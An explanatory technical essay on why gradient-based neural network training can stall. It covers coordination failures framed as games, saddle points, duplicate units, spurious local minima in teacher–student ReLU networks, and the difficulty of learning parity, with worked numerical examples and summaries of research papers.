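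If $p$ and $q$ start at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, the starts that lead to the worse outcome form a triangle with two sides of length 6/7. Its area is 18/49, so about 37% of starts end at 0.75. Gradient training gets about 0.91 on average, while a global planner would always get 1. Most starts lead to the optimum here, and the loss from missing it is moderate.

Gemp and colleagues report that 3/7 of starts, or about 43%, reach the worse outcome. This is correct when players take turns and each switches straight to the best reply to the other's current choice. If the first player moves first, it chooses action 1 whenever $q$ is below 3/7, and the second player then replies with action 2. If the second player moves first, the share is again 3/7. With simultaneous gradient steps, as in ordinary training, the share is 18/49, or about 37%.

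Players who choose their best replies can also get stuck in games with continuous choices. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) describes a two-player game in which a single score measures how well the players do together. The score peaks at 5 when both choose 0. If the first player starts at 4, the second replies with −4, and neither can then gain by moving alone. The paper shows that this can't happen in its setting if the collective part of the benefit is smooth.

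### Do neurons free-ride?

A different explanation for bad joint outcomes is that individual parts get too little credit for useful work. Zaitseva, Tomilov and Gusarova (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training*, model the neurons in a layer as players in a public goods game, the standard economic model of free riding. A neuron can learn a feature, such as redness, that is most useful in combination with features learned by other neurons. Or it can learn a shortcut that works on the training data, such as a blob that responds to red cars. If $k$ of the $N$ neurons learn combinable features, each neuron gets a payoff of

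$$\frac{\kappa k}{N}-\text{cost},$$

where the cost is $c$ for a neuron that contributes and zero for one that takes the shortcut.

Suppose there are 10 neurons, $\kappa=5$ and $c=1$. A neuron that contributes gives up 1 and adds 5 to the total benefit, but gets back only a tenth of that 5, or 0.5. It therefore loses 0.5 by contributing, whatever the others do. So none contributes and all get 0, although each would get 4 if all contributed. Zaitseva and colleagues equate this outcome with a poor local minimum of ordinary training.

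But backpropagation gives each neuron the slope of the whole loss. In this example, that slope is the full benefit of 5 from the neuron's contribution, minus the cost of 1 if the cost is also in the loss. Even with the cost subtracted, each neuron has a net slope of 4 towards contributing, so gradient descent leads all ten to contribute. The free riding came entirely from assuming that each neuron responds to a tenth of the benefit and all of the cost.

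Dividing both equally wouldn't cause free riding either. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, treat attention heads as players. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from other words in the text to the current one.) They assign each head a fixed share of the loss and prove that this only rescales the head's slope. A head with a tenth of the loss moves a tenth as far in the same direction, so the settings where all the slopes are zero stay the same. However, their model also penalizes each head in full for large weights, so using ten equal shares amounts to training on the undivided loss with a penalty ten times as strong.

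Chakrabarti and Balachundar nevertheless argue that training leads to inefficient equilibria, in which heads duplicate one another's work and make correlated errors. They measure inefficiency against a different objective, which adds penalties for redundancy and for the amount of information each head carries. When they trained a language model with extra penalties of this kind, its scores on six tests of false or misleading answers improved by about 8% on average, while its scores on tests of knowledge barely changed. This is evidence that the added penalties can be useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary training missed weights that would have done better on the original loss.

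### How many parts have to move together

To get a coordination failure back when every neuron receives the whole benefit, the contributions have to be complementary. Let each of the ten neurons now choose an effort $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that the benefit depends on all of them:

$$V=50\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}-(x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_{10}).$$

If every neuron makes full effort, the payoff is 40, the same total as when all ten contribute in the original game. But if the others make no effort, one neuron's effort only lowers the payoff. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for all the neurons to do nothing, even though no neuron can free-ride.

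Starting halfway doesn't help. If every effort is 0.5, the slope for each neuron is $50\times0.5^9-1$, or about −0.9, so gradient ascent reduces all the efforts to zero. With equal starting efforts, the neurons reach the good outcome only if each starts above about 0.65. The threshold rises with the number of indispensable parts. If the benefit at full effort stays at 5 per part, two parts need to start above 0.1 and a hundred parts need to start above about 0.94. (The two-part version is the earlier two-weight example with every payoff multiplied by ten.)

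Complementarity is much less of an obstacle when no single part is indispensable. If $S$ is the sum of the ten efforts, a benefit of $S^2/2$ also reaches 50 at full effort, and each neuron's effort still makes the others' more valuable. The slope for each neuron is now $S-1$. Doing nothing is still stable, but gradient ascent reaches the good outcome whenever the initial efforts add up to more than 1, or more than 0.1 each on average. A circuit that needs all its stages is therefore far harder to build from scattered, partly formed pieces than one in which several partial contributions are already useful together.

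The public goods model of Zaitseva and colleagues lacks this feature because its payoff is linear in the number of contributors. Contributing changes a neuron's payoff by $\kappa/N-c$ however many others contribute. The paper describes a tipping point beyond which contributing becomes worthwhile for everyone, but a critical mass of contributors raises the payoff of neurons that take the shortcut just as much as that of neurons that contribute.

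The supposed tipping point is the motivation for gradient dropout, a training method in which every neuron keeps producing output but receives its gradient only with probability $p$. This is meant to let a neuron that has begun to learn a combinable feature sometimes keep it long enough for other neurons to learn features that combine with it. Averaged over the random choices, the updates in each layer keep their usual direction but become smaller, so the method mainly adds noise. Noise can help training leave a shallow trap, but it can just as well disrupt a useful, partly built group of neurons.

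The experiments gave mixed results. The researchers trained networks with five hidden layers on small tables of data and tested how well they handled noisy inputs. They report that the method improved accuracy on a breast cancer dataset at $p=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, and reduced errors under heavy noise when predicting student performance and wine quality at $p=0.9$. The method generally made every measure worse on a car evaluation dataset, and often did so on an eye movement dataset.

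Even the improvements are hard to interpret. The paper's baseline is $p=0$, which it describes as the case without the method, but by its own definition the affected layers don't learn at $p=0$. Ordinary backpropagation corresponds to $p=1$, which isn't among the values listed as tested. The experiments measure resistance to noise, which can improve without the training loss falling, so they also don't show that the method helped networks escape a bad equilibrium.

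### What individual success guarantees

*Deep Online Convex Optimization by Putting Forecaster to Sleep* (Balduzzi, 2015) uses game theory more carefully. It treats each unit of a network as a player whose loss is the error of the whole network, so all players have the same payoff. Its result covers networks of rectifiers, units that output their weighted sum of inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero for some input is "asleep", meaning that it has no effect on the network's output for that input and gets no update.

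Balduzzi observes that each unit's optimization problem is much easier than the whole network's. If the error is convex in the network's output, as the squared error is, then it is also convex in a unit's own weights while that unit is awake and the other units stay fixed. For example, $(1-uv)^2$ isn't convex in $u$ and $v$ together, but with $v$ fixed at 1 it becomes $(1-u)^2$, which is convex and has a single minimum.

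A unit's regret is the difference between its average loss during training and the average loss it would have had with the best single choice of weights in hindsight, given what the other units did. If each unit's problem is convex, gradient descent with suitable step sizes and limits on the weights shrinks this regret towards zero, even though the problem changes from step to step as the other units learn. Balduzzi uses this guarantee to show that backpropagation converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could have lowered its average loss by sticking to one fixed choice instead. Here the players are the units, and the pattern is the whole sequence of weight settings during training. The units' regret sets an upper limit on how far training is from such an equilibrium.

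The result describes the average over a training run, but engineers use the final weights. Balduzzi expects the two to be close after long training on a lot of data, though he doesn't prove it. A later version of the work, *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016), shows that rectifier networks converge to a critical point at a rate that depends on the units' regret. He leaves the conditions for reaching a local minimum to future research.

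Low regret also doesn't rule out joint improvements, because regret compares each unit's choices only with others that the same unit could have made alone. In the network with output $uv$ that starts at $u=v=0$, changing either weight alone cannot lower the loss. Both units therefore have exactly zero regret throughout training, although the loss stays at 1 and changing both weights together could reduce it to zero.

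## Why do parts stay idle or identical, and how do they break out?

In the ten-neuron example, doing nothing was stable because each neuron's effort carried a penalty whether or not the others made any effort. Without that penalty, each neuron's slope at zero effort is exactly zero instead of −1, and once all ten make even slight effort, more effort from any of them helps. Doing nothing is then a saddle, a setting where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to a lower loss.

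Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it moves very slowly near a saddle, where the slope is almost zero. Parts of a network can end up there because each is useless without the others, or because they are copies of one another and receive the same update at every step.

### Parts that are useless alone

The earlier network with output $uv$ can be extended to a product of $k$ weights. With the input and the correct output still equal to 1, and a factor of ½ to simplify the slopes, the loss is

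$$L=\tfrac12\,(1-w_1w_2\cdots w_k)^2 .$$

The slope for each weight contains the product of all the other weights. With four weights of 0.01 each, every slope is about $-0.000001$.

Suppose all the weights start at the same small value $\varepsilon$. They then have equal slopes and stay equal, so we can follow their common value $w$. It's easiest to treat training as a smooth movement, known as gradient flow, in which time is the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size. The common value then grows at the rate

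$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(1-w^k)\,w^{k-1},$$

which is almost exactly $w^{k-1}$ while $w$ is small. Growing from $\varepsilon$ to around 1 therefore takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ time units for $k=2$ and about $\varepsilon^{-(k-2)}/(k-2)$ for larger $k$.

| Number of weights | Time from $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Time from $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

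With a step size of 0.1, the four-weight network needs about 50,000 steps from the larger start and five million from the smaller one.

The loss barely changes for the first 99% of that time. Four weights that start at 0.01 take three quarters of the wait to reach 0.02. After 4,950 time units each weight has reached 0.1, but the output is only 0.0001 and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4999. The next 50 units raise each weight to about 0.9 and the output to about two thirds, so the loss drops suddenly.

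The second-order terms show why two weights escape so much faster than three or four. Write $P$ for the product of the weights and multiply out the loss:

$$L=\tfrac12-P+\tfrac12P^2 .$$

For $k=2$, the term $-P$ is the cross term $-w_1w_2$, so the Hessian at zero again shows that raising both weights together would help. A saddle like this, with a direction in which the loss curves downwards, is called strict. For $k=3$, the lowest-order term is $-w_1w_2w_3$, so the Hessian at zero is all zeros. The same is true for every larger $k$, so even a method that used every pairwise cross term would have no basis for moving the weights.

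More weights also have to move together. When four weights are all at zero, changing only three of them doesn't change the output, because the product stays at zero until the fourth changes too.

This assumed that the weights start with the same sign. If they start at 0.01 and −0.01, their product is negative, and training pushes both towards zero, where they stay. But this happens only if the two weights exactly cancel. If they start at 0.01 and −0.009, their sum is 0.001, and while the weights are near zero, the sum grows in proportion to its size. Both weights become positive after about 1.5 time units, and they approach 1 after about 7.6 units instead of 4.6.

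Whatever $k$ is, gradient flow can get stuck only if at least two weights start out balanced, with exactly the same size. The square of every weight changes at the same rate, $2P(1-P)$, so the difference between any two squares never changes. At any saddle of this loss, at least two weights are zero, so their squares are equal and must have been equal from the start. If all the starting weights differ in size, the loss eventually falls to zero, though it may take a very long time.

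### How long deep networks wait

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) uses a similar chain of weights to introduce a much more general result. The result covers fully connected networks in which each hidden unit passes its weighted sum through a smooth function that is nearly linear near zero, such as tanh. The $r$ layers nearest the input start with weights of size $\varepsilon$, and the rest with weights of ordinary size. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the time to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle doesn't grow if $r=1$, grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r=2$, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more.

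The delay therefore depends on how many layers start small, and total depth changes it only by a constant factor. In a fifty-layer network where two layers start small, the delay is logarithmic, as in the two-weight example. If four layers start small, halving their starting size quadruples the delay.

The proof uses an approximate balance between squared weights. When the weights are near zero, the network is almost linear, so the difference in total squared weight between neighbouring layers hardly changes and the small layers grow together. Rawal and DeWeese reduce the whole network to one feedback loop, in which a stronger signal through the first layer makes the output match the target better, and the better match makes that signal grow faster.

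The wait also depends on the data, through the quantity

$$\Gamma=\lVert\mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert ,$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $y$ is the correct output, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. If other features of the problem stay comparable, doubling this correlation halves the wait. Because $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is a vector, several features of the target can partly cancel and leave only a weak signal. In the tests, escape times predicted from $\Gamma$ were off by about 0.8% on average, while predictions from the sum of the features' separate strengths were off by about 49%.

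Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law on images of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, with both artificial targets and the real class labels. They set the unknown constant from one measurement (or one for each $r$ when they varied $r$) and predicted the other escape times, which closely matched the measured ones. The predictions still held when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary or stochastic gradient descent.

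The theorem assumes that the network has a single output and trains on squared error. It excludes rectifiers because they have a kink at zero. The starting weights must already give the output a small positive overlap with the target. The correlation $\Gamma$ must also be nonzero, which rules out some simple targets. For example, if the correct output is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, neither input correlates with it, and the theorem gives no escape time. The theorem covers only the first escape.

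Engineers can largely avoid this delay by starting with larger weights. If the four weights in the product example start at 0.5, they reach 0.9 in about two time units. But weights that start large enough stay close to their starting values throughout training, while weights that start small change a lot and adapt to the features in the data, as Kumar and Haupt (2025) explain in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*.

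### Units that are copies of each other

Larger starting weights don't help if two units have exactly the same ones. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, give a small example, a network with two exponential units and output

$$F(x)=a_1e^{w_1x}+a_2e^{w_2x}.$$

A small change in $a_1$ changes the output at the rate $e^{w_1x}$, and a small change in $w_1$ changes it at the rate $a_1xe^{w_1x}$. The formulas for the second unit are the same with the subscripts changed. Backpropagation finds the slopes of the loss by multiplying these rates by a number that depends only on the network's output and the correct answer, so it is the same for both units. So if $a_1=a_2$ and $w_1=w_2$, the two units get identical updates and remain identical.

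This argument works for any data and any loss function. Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem that characterises all the sets of weight settings that gradient flow can never leave, whatever the data and the loss. They assume that the network's output is a very smooth function of its weights and inputs. In the two-unit example, the only such set is the one where the units are copies. Gradient flow also cannot enter this set from outside in a finite time, so two units that start out different can become extremely similar but never exact copies.

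A numerical example shows how copying can increase error. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct output is $e^x+e^{-x}$, or about 3.09, 2 and 3.09. Two different units fit this perfectly, with $a_1=a_2=1$, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$. Two identical units can only produce a single exponential curve. The best such curve is a flat line at 2.72, with $w_1=w_2=0$ and $a_1=a_2=1.36$, and its total squared error is about 0.79.

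At that setting, changing the two weights of either unit alone can't reduce the error, however large the change. Moving only one exponent by a small $\delta$ raises the error by about $2.7\delta^2$. But moving one exponent up by $\delta$ and the other down by $\delta$ lowers the error by about $2\delta^2$. The flat line is a symmetric saddle, a saddle at which interchangeable units are identical and so receive identical updates. Those updates can't move the two units apart, which is what escaping the saddle requires.

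### Two taxis with one plan

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study the same difficulty in common-payoff games. In their main example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. If the taxis drive to work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

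$$U=1+p+q-2pq .$$

If both taxis run the same program, $p$ and $q$ are equal and the payoff is $1+2p-2p^2$. This is highest at $p=0.5$, where each taxi tosses a coin and the expected payoff is 1.5. Neither taxi can then improve the payoff alone, because the slope with respect to $p$ is $1-2q$, which is 0 at $q=0.5$ whatever $p$ is, and the same holds for $q$. But if one taxi moves to $0.5+\delta$ and the other to $0.5-\delta$, the payoff rises to $1.5+2\delta^2$. It reaches 2 when one taxi always drives to work and the other always drives home.

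The first of their two main theorems explains why neither taxi can improve the payoff alone. Suppose the interchangeable players in a common-payoff game all use the same strategy. If they can't raise the payoff by all making the same small change, then no single player can raise it by any change, however large. To see why, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let every interchangeable player shift a tiny probability $\eta$ to that action. The chance that exactly one player switches is proportional to $\eta$, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to $\eta^2$. When $\eta$ is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the shared change would raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

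A team that has trained one shared policy to such a point therefore gains nothing from retraining one agent while the others stay fixed, so at least two agents have to change for the team to improve.

The second theorem gives the condition for a small joint change to be enough. Except in certain games with exact ties in their payoffs, the shared strategy is also a local optimum among strategies that can differ between players if and only if it involves no randomising. The taxis toss coins, so a small difference between their strategies helps.

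Emmons and colleagues also describe a team of ten robots that each choose between actions a, b and c. The team gets a reward of 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If identical robots tried for the larger reward, they would do best to choose b 10% of the time and c 90% of the time, but they would succeed in only 39% of rounds. Their best shared strategy is therefore always to choose a. Because this strategy involves no randomising, no small change improves it, even if the robots are free to differ. This makes it a local optimum rather than a saddle, but the team loses very little by staying there.

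To find out how common the unstable case is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game 20 times for the best shared strategy, half the time with a standard local optimiser and half with a simulation of evolving populations. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best strategy they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions. It was never randomised in games where the highest payoffs always come from everyone choosing the same action.

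These percentages are shares of games, not of training runs, and a single attempt often missed the best strategy. They are also weak evidence of how often neural network training encounters symmetric saddles, since a network's loss isn't a random table of payoffs. The contrast between the two classes of game is more useful, because it shows that identical players can lose a lot when they should specialise but lose nothing when they should all do the same thing. Hidden units mostly need to specialise, because duplicating a unit does little more than increasing the original's output weight would.

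### What breaks the tie

If the taxis follow their own slopes, the gap between their probabilities grows at the rate

$$\frac{d(p-q)}{dt}=2(p-q).$$

A gap of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 3.5 time units, and a gap of one millionth takes only twice as long, but a gap of exactly zero never grows.

The same arithmetic applies near any strict saddle. The distance from the saddle along a downward-curving direction grows exponentially, so even a tiny initial distance is enough to escape. Only a thin set of starting points leads to the saddle, and weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of landing in that set. Lee and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2016. As Rawal and DeWeese summarise it, gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles. This is the main reason engineers choose random starting weights instead of giving every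 unit the same ones.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a quick escape. Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent without added noise can take exponentially long to get past a series of saddles. Each delay can lengthen the next, because the weights may move closer to the next saddle's ridge while still near the current saddle. Other researchers proved that adding noise makes escape efficient if the saddle has a downward-curving direction and the noise meets certain conditions.

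Those conditions matter because the ordinary noise in stochastic gradient descent doesn't separate exact copies. Two identical units get the same slopes on every sample of the data. Zhao and colleagues' result holds for any dataset, so it also holds for each small batch. Sampling also doesn't help weights that start at exactly zero in the product example, since their slopes are zero for every data point. Sampling noise can change the size of an existing difference between two units, but something else has to create that difference.

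Random starting weights usually do that, and so does any noise that affects units separately. For instance, the gradient dropout of Zaitseva and colleagues would separate copies because it withholds updates from randomly chosen neurons. Random choices of action can do it too. Suppose the two taxis are tossing coins and each learns from its own choices by the method of Peshkin and colleagues. If one happens to drive to work while the other drives home, they receive 2, and each becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, so $p$ and $q$ move apart. If the taxis instead pool their experience to update a single shared program, no amount of noise will separate them. The obstacle is then the decision to share the program, which gradient descent can't reverse.

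Small steps also help the parts to separate in a coordinated way. In the random games with unstable solutions, Emmons and colleagues altered the payoffs very slightly, in the most harmful direction, and then had all the players switch to their best replies simultaneously. The expected payoff fell by between 56% and 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. In the taxi example, if driving to work has a tiny advantage and both taxis switch to it completely, nobody takes the other group home. Gradient descent with small steps recalculates each taxi's slope long before either has switched completely, so a small initial difference can settle which taxi goes where.

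### From one saddle to the next

A network has many parts, and they needn't all break out together. Suppose a network contains two separate pairs of weights. The product of the first pair should be 1 and the product of the second pair should be 0.25, so that the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-u_1v_1)^2+\tfrac12(0.25-u_2v_2)^2 .$$

If all four weights start at 0.01, the first pair grows at four times the rate of the second. It breaks out after about 4.6 time units, and the second pair follows after about 16. In between, the loss stays near 0.03 because training has reached a new saddle, where the first pair has finished growing and the second is still almost idle.

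Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network becomes more complex with each drop. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that observed stepwise loss curves in several kinds of image-processing network as researchers varied the size of the starting weights or how strongly the network adapts its features.

Kumar and Haupt explain part of the process for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. These include rectifier networks, which the escape-time theorem does not cover. Kumar and Haupt consider saddles where some hidden neurons are idle, meaning that all their incoming and outgoing weights are zero. An idle neuron resembles the two-weight example because its incoming weights have no effect while its outgoing weights are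 zero, and vice versa.

Kumar and Haupt prove that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During that time, the nearly idle neurons' weights stay small but turn towards particular directions. This settles what those neurons will respond to once their weights grow, even though the loss barely changes. In experiments, training then left the saddle and approached another one with a similar pattern of idle neurons, activating a new group at each stage. Kumar and Haupt didn't prove this later part, and they describe the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

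The order in which parts break out depends on the task as well as the architecture. In the setting of Rawal and DeWeese, when the network has a single output, all the features of the target contribute to one vector of correlations. Early in training, the network's responses to them therefore grow together instead of in separate steps, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. Separate steps can still come later, or in networks with several outputs, where the correlations form a matrix with several directions of different strength. The two-pair example has two such directions.

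Copying hidden units also explains why large networks have saddles that correspond to the solutions of smaller ones. If one hidden unit in a trained network is copied and its outgoing weight is divided between the two copies, the output is unchanged, and if all the slopes were zero before, they are still zero. In the earlier example, the best single exponential is the flat line at 2.72. Splitting it this way gives two units that contribute 1.36 each, which is the symmetric saddle. Training the larger network can improve on the smaller one's solution if the copies separate.

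Separating the copies doesn't always lower the loss. It can't, for instance, if the smaller network already fits the data perfectly. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (Thériault and Tantari, 2025) shows that it can in one family of models, which classify an input by comparing it with learned prototypes. The weights that a small model in this family learns correspond to unstable saddles in larger ones. Thériault and Tantari therefore train a small model first and then enlarge it, which they report greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Kumar and Haupt's training method, Neuron Pursuit, is similar. It starts with one neuron in each layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights and trains again. Both methods construct a way out of the saddle instead of waiting for small random differences to grow.

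### Delay or trap?

A saddle by itself traps training permanently only if the start is exceptional, such as exact copies or weights at exactly zero, or if the design forces parts to share weights. From an ordinary random start, it delays training. The evidence is strongest for strict saddles, where a general theorem applies. The theorem doesn't cover the flatter saddles that appear when three or more small factors depend on one another, but training still escapes them in the product example and in the networks that Rawal and DeWeese analyse.

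A delay can matter as much as a trap because, as Rawal and DeWeese point out, anything a network hasn't learned when its computing budget runs out is missing from the final model. If the four-weight network starts at 0.01 and stops training after 4,000 time units, its output is still practically zero, even though the gradient pointed in a useful direction at every step.

Such a failure is usually much easier to fix than a bad local minimum, where waiting longer doesn't help. Larger starting weights are enough to fix the four-weight network, and duplicate units will separate if they start out slightly different. The very long delays also depend on several layers having unusually small starting weights, so the theory gives little reason to expect them in networks whose starting weights carry a strong signal through every layer.

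## How often does gradient descent end where a global planner would not?

To count how often gradient descent settles at a bad local minimum, researchers need a problem whose lowest possible loss they know. They can get one by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that has the same design and fixed weights. The student could copy the teacher exactly and reach a loss of zero, so any run that settles above zero has missed a solution that a global planner would find.

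Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran this test on very simple networks. The teacher adds up the outputs of $k$ rectifiers, each with its own input, and the inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve. The average loss over all possible inputs has an exact formula in this set-up, so there is no sampling noise. For each size, they trained 1,000 students from ordinary random starting weights until the slopes were almost zero. They then used a computer-assisted proof to check that the runs had stopped next to true local minima.

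| Units in the teacher | Runs at a bad minimum, student of equal size | Runs at a bad minimum, one spare unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Safran and Shamir found that 94% of runs ended at a bad minimum when the student and teacher networks each had 20 units. They found no bad minima when the student had at least two more units than the teacher, but they only tested students with up to 20 units.

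These failures were frequent but small. At 20 units, the average loss at the bad minima was 0.033, about 1% of the loss of about 3.4 that would come from always guessing the teacher's average output.

### Anatomy of a bad minimum

Three of the 1,000 six-unit students stopped at essentially the same bad minimum, whose weights Safran and Shamir report. Five of the student's units each nearly match a different teacher unit, with a weight of 0.99 on that teacher unit's input, but they also have a weight of 0.31 on the sixth teacher unit's input. The student's sixth unit has a weight of −0.60 on that same input, so it points away from the teacher unit it should copy.

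We can put these weights into the loss formula to see what would happen if one unit changed alone. The loss at the minimum is 0.025. If the sixth unit becomes an exact copy of the missing teacher unit, the loss rises to about 0.38, because the other five already respond to that input. If one of the other five becomes an exact copy of its own teacher unit, the loss rises to about 0.046. If all six make these changes together, the loss falls to zero.

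This looks very much like a coordination failure. (It isn't proof of a Nash equilibrium, since some other large change to a single unit might still help.)

If we add a seventh unit with tiny weights that point towards the missing teacher unit, the old stopping point is no longer a minimum. The loss falls at a rate of about 0.034 as this unit grows, so gradient descent starts to enlarge it immediately, and none of the other six has to move first.

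Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved a more general result for the same kind of network. At any bad minimum of a student no larger than its teacher, there is at least one unit that can be split into two, pointing the same way and adding up to the original, to turn the minimum into a saddle with a way down. The proof assumes that the lengths of the units' weight vectors add up to no more than $k$. Nobody has proved that this assumption always holds, but it held at every minimum the researchers found in 500 ordinary runs for each size from 6 to 100. In their checks, splitting any of the units produced such a saddle.

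The theorem doesn't rule out bad minima in the larger network, since new ones can form. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) worked out exactly how many spare units it takes to remove certain symmetric families of minima. One spare unit removes the most symmetric family. Another family, with the same pattern as the six-unit example, first appears at six units. With one spare unit, it first appears at eight, which is also the smallest size at which Safran and Shamir found a bad minimum with a spare unit. Two spare units remove the whole family.

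Using more units than a task needs, which engineers call over-parameterisation, also helps at the start of training, because it raises the chance that some group of units already lies near a useful combination. Suppose a pair of units has a 90% chance of starting where gradient descent can't make it useful. If a network has 20 such pairs with independent starting weights, the chance that all of them start badly is only about 12%. Units in a real network interact, so this calculation is only an illustration.

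*Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (2018) proves a much stronger result, but it relies on an artificial change to the network and its loss. It adds a special exponential unit and a penalty on that unit, and proves that the new loss has no bad local minima. The special unit is inactive at every local minimum. The theorem describes where training could stop, but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent makes progress quickly.

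### Channels that lead to infinity

Copying a unit, as in the previous section, gives a line of settings with the same loss, one for each way of dividing the output weight between the copies. Parts of that line can be local minima instead of saddles. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 10% and 30% of runs ended at such minima in very small networks whose units had no bias (an adjustable constant added to a unit's weighted sum). Almost all of these minima disappeared when the researchers added biases.

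They found a different structure that didn't disappear. Training can enter a long channel along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Two units' incoming weights become more and more alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example, the pair might have incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and output weights of 50 and −50. Later the incoming weights might be 1.001 and 0.999 and the output weights 500 and −500. The two large outputs nearly cancel, and what remains is close to

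$$x\,\sigma'(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the fixed function that each unit applies and $\sigma'$ is its slope. The pair therefore approaches a computation that neither unit could perform alone, and gets closer to it the further training goes.

Martinelli and colleagues started all these runs from ordinary random weights. On every dataset, the runs had a substantial probability of entering a channel, and that probability was higher when the function to be learned was rougher. Losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, so there is little sign that ending up in a channel is worse. In a channel, gradient descent coordinates two units very precisely but never finishes coordinating them.

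The channels also show why local minima are hard to count outside specially built problems. Without careful inspection, a run in a channel looks like one that has settled at a flat minimum. Because it is hard to verify that a stalled learner is near a true local minimum, Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, had already proposed the term "effective local minimum" for any place where a learner has stopped making visible progress. Under that definition, some of the worst obstacles are places where the gradient only barely points the right way.

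### A rule that gives no partial credit

The sharpest proven gap between gradient methods and a planner comes from a parity problem. Each example is a random string of $n$ bits, and its answer is 1 if an odd number of $k$ particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't told which $k$ bits matter and has to work them out from the strings and their answers.

Suppose the answer is the parity of 3 hidden bits out of 30, which leaves 4,060 possible sets. If a learner guesses a wrong set, its parity matches the answer exactly half the time, even if the set contains two of the three hidden bits. The hidden bits are perfectly complementary, meaning they are useful only when all three are present, so the score for a wrong guess gives no hint about which bits to keep.

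A planner can avoid guessing by treating the examples as equations. If only bits 2 and 5 are 1 in some string and the answer is 1, then exactly one of those two bits belongs to the hidden set. Every example gives one linear equation in 30 unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. For strings of $n$ bits, this takes about $n^3$ elementary operations, regardless of the hidden set's size.

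*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for any network design, gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs a number of computational steps at least as large as a power of $n$ whose exponent grows in proportion to $k$, the size of the hidden set. With 10 hidden bits out of 30, there are about 30 million possible sets, while elimination is no harder than with fewer hidden bits.

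The gap is less absolute than it sounds, because elimination needs clean data. If even a small fraction of the answers are wrong, researchers believe every method needs about as many steps as the gradient bound requires. A global planner could still compare all the sets, but only because we assume it has unlimited computing time.

Second, the lower bounds depend on errors in the gradient. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that no method using a reasonable number of approximate gradients can solve the puzzle when the hidden bits make up a fixed share of all the bits. Their proof assumes worst-case errors, though these can be tiny. They also cite earlier work in which stochastic gradient descent solves parity efficiently on networks built so that training imitates a better algorithm. Engineers don't use such networks, but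 they show that the gap doesn't apply to every possible use of gradient descent.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Ordinary networks do learn small parity puzzles. Barak and colleagues trained many designs, including two-layer networks and a simplified transformer (the design behind modern language models), on strings of up to 30 bits, up to 4 of them hidden. Given a suitable step size, each design solved each puzzle within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. For most designs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

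Training seems to make gradual progress while the loss is flat, rather than searching at random until it hits the answer. In a random search, some runs should finish very early by luck, but Barak and colleagues saw no such runs in a million trials. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different data also took similar lengths of time. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss was flat.

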